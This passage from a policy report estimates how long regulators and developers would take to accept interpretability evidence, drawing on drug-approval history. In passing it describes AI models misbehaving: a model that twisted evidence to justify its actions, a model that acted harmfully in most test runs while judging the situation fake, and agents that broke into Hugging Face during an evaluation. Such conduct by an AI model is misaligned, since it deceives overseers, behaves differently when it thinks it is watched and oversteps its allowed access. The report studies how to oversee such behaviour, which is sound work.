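Developers can also copy a model partway through training. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more of the exercises that teach a model to accept limits. On a 10-point scale of how badly a model twisted evidence to justify its actions, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. A developer could train dozens of copies in different ways, then plot each change's effect on a probe against its effect on misconduct in simulated use. This would supply the many data points a trial-level analysis needs without releasing any of the copies. However, this is a proposal by analogy with drug trials, and the copies would all descend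 from one model.

The outcomes would also still be simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but only when it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the figure may not carry over to real situations.

Rare failures would remain hard to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that could still miss dangers that arise from a new model's abilities and never came up in older conversations.

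## How long acceptance of interpretability evidence could take

A developer could probably check an interpretability finding and decide to delay its own model within a few weeks. A standard that any developer may rely on would take far longer, perhaps three to twelve years if the process resembled the one for surrogate endpoints in drug regulation. Both estimates come from the invented timetables below. AI should make the computing and analysis much faster, but it will do less to shorten the time needed to observe real outcomes, share data between rivals and complete official review.

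### Which steps AI could shorten

| Step | Time in the drug record | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the use | FDA reviews of the letter and plan took medians of 6 and 14 months | A little |
| Standardise the measurement | Varies widely | Partly |
| Gather outcomes | 38 weeks in an HIV trial, three to five years in many fracture trials | Only simulated outcomes |
| Analyse | Part of a five-year stage for bone density | Yes, greatly |
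| Review | Ten-month target, 28 months for bone density | Partly |
| Decide | Seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, two and a half years for Makena | Hardly |

The developer and the regulator have to agree how an interpretability reading will be used before anyone takes it. For example, they might agree to delay a release if a probe finds a known trigger. AI can draft the documents quickly and might also shorten the 32 months that applicants typically spent preparing a plan for the FDA, since some of that work is presumably searching the literature and designing studies. It will probably save less time on negotiation between people with different interests.

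Standardising the measurement is partly a computing problem, because researchers can plant faults in dozens of models at once and test a probe on all of them. But Mahale ran thousands of versions of one analysis and still couldn't tell which was right, so people would have to choose a method and justify it.

Some real outcomes take longer to observe than others. Common misconduct should show up soon after a release, because people have so many conversations with a popular model. Rare or delayed harm may take longer to notice. For example, one of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents went undiscovered from January to August 2026.

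An industry-wide standard would also need records from several developers. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that many developers hesitate to share information about their models and have incentives to limit what they disclose. The SABRE team spent about five years collecting old bone density records, many of them for drugs already on sale, whereas AI companies would be handing over details of their current products. But there are fewer leading AI developers than there were owners of fracture trials, and the developers' records are already digital. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

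AI should speed up analysis most. Anthropic has already searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, which no team of people could have read. AI could also help regulators review evidence, but they would have to trust the AI that did the checking, which might come from the company under review. Regulators would also need staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that AI developers face no similar degree of oversight.

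### Three invented timetables

The next table gives three illustrative timetables for these steps. Each range is an assumption. The totals also assume that a working tool already exists, that each step starts when the previous one ends, and that no step has to be restarted after a failure.

| Step | Developer delays its own model (days) | Regulator accepts a finding for one model (months) | Standard for any developer (months) |
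|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the use | 0–7 | 1–3 | 6–24 |
| Standardise the measurement | 7–21 | 2–6 | 6–18 |
| Gather outcomes | 7–28 | 3–6 | 12–60 |
| Analyse | 1–7 | 0.5–1 | 1–6 |
| Review | 3–14 | 2–10 | 10–28 |
| Decide | 1–7 | 0.5–2 | 3–6 |
| **Total** | **19–84 days** | **9–28 months** | **38–142 months** |

In the developer's timetable, agreeing on how to use the evidence takes no time if the company has already written down which probe reading would delay a release. Standardising the probe means retraining it for the new model and checking it on copies of the model with planted faults. The outcomes are all simulated. The timetable's inputs are guesses, and a real developer might move faster by checking less. Anthropic set aside only 24 hours for its alignment review of Mythos Preview before employees began using the model widely.

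The regulator's timetable uses two of the FDA's targets: three months to review a letter of intent and ten months to review a full package. The six-month upper limit for standardising comes from a legislative framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the framework would give developers six months to hire an independent evaluator. Data on outcomes would come from simulated use and the records of earlier models. Two months for a decision is optimistic, because the process could easily take longer if a developer fought the decision.

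For the industry standard, the upper limits come mostly from the FDA's record. The median review times for a letter and a plan add up to 20 months, which the table rounds up to 24 because several developers would have to agree. The 60 months for outcomes and 28 for review match the bone density project, so the total comes close to the twelve years that project took. The lower total, a little over three years, assumes that developers agree from the start to share their records, and is well below the estimates of 61 and 77 months for a typical FDA qualification.

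If AI made the analysis instant, the standard would still take 37 to 136 months. If all the outcome data were also available immediately, it would take 25 to 76 months, which people would spend agreeing, standardising, reviewing and deciding.

### The proposed wait between model generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that period, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026).

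The wait is meant to slow the cycle of AI building better AI, and Amodei doesn't present it as time to validate interpretability tools. The wait also restricts only one use of a model, so it wouldn't by itself stop a public release. Still, it is a useful measure of how much time evaluators might get.

Only the developer's timetable comes close to fitting within the proposed waits. The developer would need between 19 and 84 days. A timetable of 84 days would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and even 19 days would exceed Anthropic's 14-day wait. The regulator would need at least nine months, about three times the longest proposed wait.

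The wait would recur with each big advance, so the total could be longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself, and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days, 12 to 18 months.

Those sums probably overstate the delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best AI they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse than the one being held back. The result depends on one forecasting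 model, but the mechanism is plausible.

Longer waits are a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waited alone for the regulator to finish its timetable would probably fall behind its competitors. A law could impose the same wait on every US company, but Parekh reports that Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, so even a nationwide wait of nine months could use up most of it.

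### Amodei's 2025 forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He compared the goal to an MRI scan. Anthropic also aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

That target looks ambitious. In the AuditBench tests, the investigator found the planted fault in 44% of attempts with the best tool that read or altered activations. Anthropic may have better unpublished tools, and there is still time before 2027. But a tool would have to improve a great deal to find faults reliably, as the target requires.

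Amodei was forecasting when the tools would work, and regulators might not accept them until later. If work on an industry standard began now, the hypothetical timetable would end between early 2030 and late 2038. If regulators waited for reliable tools before starting, it would end between about 2033 and 2047. The later dates count some work twice, because studies showing that a tool is reliable would also supply much of the evidence for a standard.

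Amodei also warned in the essay that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the forecast date for reliable interpretability tools. He argued that a lead of one or two years over autocracies could give interpretability time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he again hoped for an extra year or two, this time from slowing down. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not provide that extra time.

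Acceptance could come sooner than forecast if AI speeds up interpretability research. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. With the same speedup, five years of research would take a little over two and a half. But the models researchers are studying would also be changing faster, so interpretability tools might not catch up.

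### Why drug approval may be a poor model

Carpenter and Ezell argue that several conditions that make drug approval workable are missing for the most capable AI models:

- A drug is a particular molecule, so everyone knows what the regulator has approved. Customers can retrain an AI model or build it into other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.
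- Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have data on how often they happen. Many possible harms from AI have never happened, and nobody knows how to assign them probabilities.
- Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists, so a company can't easily hide one. An AI developer can test a model privately and show the regulator only some of the results.
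- A developer might train a model without telling anyone, or move to a country with weaker rules. A model can also be dangerous before release if someone steals it, whereas an abandoned drug is not much of a risk sitting on a shelf.

The second problem may be the hardest to fix. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to regulators' tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Probes have the same weakness. Researchers also can't collect outcomes for a harm that nobody has defined, so the longest step in the timetable might never finish.

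Other parts of the argument have weakened since 2024. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which makes it harder to hide tests from them. Carpenter and Ezell themselves point out that the companies supplying computing power may notice a very large training run. They claim only that the conditions for drug-style approval of AI might not exist yet, not that such approval is impossible.

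Twelve years for an AI standard would be quick compared with drug approval, which took "the better part of a century" to develop. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need permission before selling most drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962.

### Evidence that goes out of date

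Old trials of a drug still apply to it because the molecule hasn't changed. But Anthropic released a new AI model about every ten weeks in 2026. At that pace, even if the regulator in the hypothetical timetable took only nine months to accept a finding about one model, Anthropic could release three more in the meantime.

Evidence can become outdated even if the developer doesn't release a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and people start using it differently. They describe four levels of audit assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company.

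A regulator could avoid some of this delay by accepting a procedure instead of a reading, such as a fixed way of retraining a probe and testing it on planted faults. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure for each new model. The procedure might stay valid for years, even though each reading would apply to only one model. This proposal is an inference from the drug record, and it would fail if a new model represented its faults in a way the procedure couldn't detect.

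### What a crisis can speed up

AI regulators have one advantage over the FDA because they have no old method like the original QT test to replace. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, since they would also start without experienced reviewers or past cases to draw on.

Crises can also speed up rulemaking. Carpenter and Ezell attribute the drug laws of the 1930s and 1962 to crises combined with advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI had a crisis in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for his September call to slow frontier development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* on 14 September that major developers had backed him while policymakers struggled to agree. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess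 its models and safety practices, and METR published findings in November.

The companies agreed remarkably quickly on access and pace, but they didn't settle which interpretability findings should delay a release. A crisis can't produce the studies needed to answer that question. HIV was a special case because the epidemic itself produced the outcome data.

A crisis can also set back acceptance of a measurement, as the fluoride trial did for bone density. If a developer released a model because interpretability tools found no problems in it, and the model then did serious harm, regulators might reject similar evidence for years, even from better tools.

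### Writing the standard early

Regulators could set their evidence requirements for interpretability tools before the tools are ready. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that drug agencies set out now what it would take to accept AI-based methods, including methods for validating biomarkers and developing surrogate endpoints, so that the agencies can adopt them as soon as they work. Extending this recommendation to interpretability is an inference, but it seems a natural one.

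It would move the first two steps in the regulator's timetable to before the model exists, leaving 6 to 19 months of work instead of 9 to 28. That saving is worthwhile, but the remaining time is still much longer than a 90-day wait.

The danger is choosing the wrong test. According to the same essay, in 2023 and 2024, laws written in advance risked creating pointless requirements while missing the most serious dangers. In 2025 Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make them disclose how they used interpretability before release. A bad early standard could also be hard to replace, as the QT test was.

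Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying performance and leaving the method open. For example, they could require a tool to catch all 29 planted faults in a test, with a stated limit on false alarms. Developers could then use any tool that passed. But they might design tools that catch planted faults and miss natural ones, so someone else should choose the planted faults and keep them secret.

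### Provisional acceptance that expires

A regulator could accept a promising tool for, say, a year while researchers collect better evidence. Developers could then use it sooner, and their experience would help test it. The drawback is that people may trust the tool more than they should during that time.

The FDA's experience suggests that the follow-up studies often don't happen on time. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had completed 26. Similarly, fewer than half of the older accelerated approvals for cancer drugs led to proof that patients lived longer or better.

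An expiry date would help because acceptance would end unless the developer produced new evidence, whereas accelerated approval continues until the FDA withdraws it. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review.

Frequent renewals would take staff time that regulators may not have. Regulators would also face pressure to extend a deadline if a popular model depended on the tool. If they refused, they might have to judge the next model without any internal evidence.

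### Narrow uses

Accepting a tool for one narrow purpose requires less evidence than accepting it for broad use. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a document called a Validity Case, which ties each claim to its evidence and to the uses that the evidence supports. If the evidence fails, the institution has to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions that relied on it. They discuss AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the approach would also suit an interpretability probe.

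Their reasoning helps show which claims to avoid. If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is true. A developer might therefore show that a reading predicts rule-breaking long before it can show that the model intends to deceive anyone. The prediction may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to delay a release.

Accepting tools only for narrow uses would mean more reviews. If regulators worried about 20 kinds of fault and each needed its own probe, they would have 20 sets of evidence to review. Developers might also use a tool for more than regulators had accepted it for, as doctors prescribed flecainide beyond its approved use.

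### A lower bar for pausing

The quickest remedy is to require less evidence to pause a model than to approve it, as regulators do with drugs that are not yet on sale.

How much delay false alarms cause depends on how long each pause lasts. Suppose developers want to release 50 models, one of which has a dangerous fault. A probe catches such faults 90% of the time and wrongly flags 20% of safe models, so it would flag about ten of the 49 safe ones. The total delay to safe models would be about 590 days if each pause lasted 60 days, and more than seven years if each lasted nine months. Regulators can therefore pause releases on weak evidence only if they can check an alarm quickly, which the developer's timetable suggests is possible.

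They would also have to decide what happens if the pause ends and nobody has confirmed or explained the alarm. If the model goes on sale, customers may assume that it passed. If the developer must first prove it safe, an alarm that only had to meet a low standard of evidence could delay release for years.

A pause without a stated standard takes effect quickly, but it also leaves the developer with no way to know what evidence would get the pause lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns that it didn't define.
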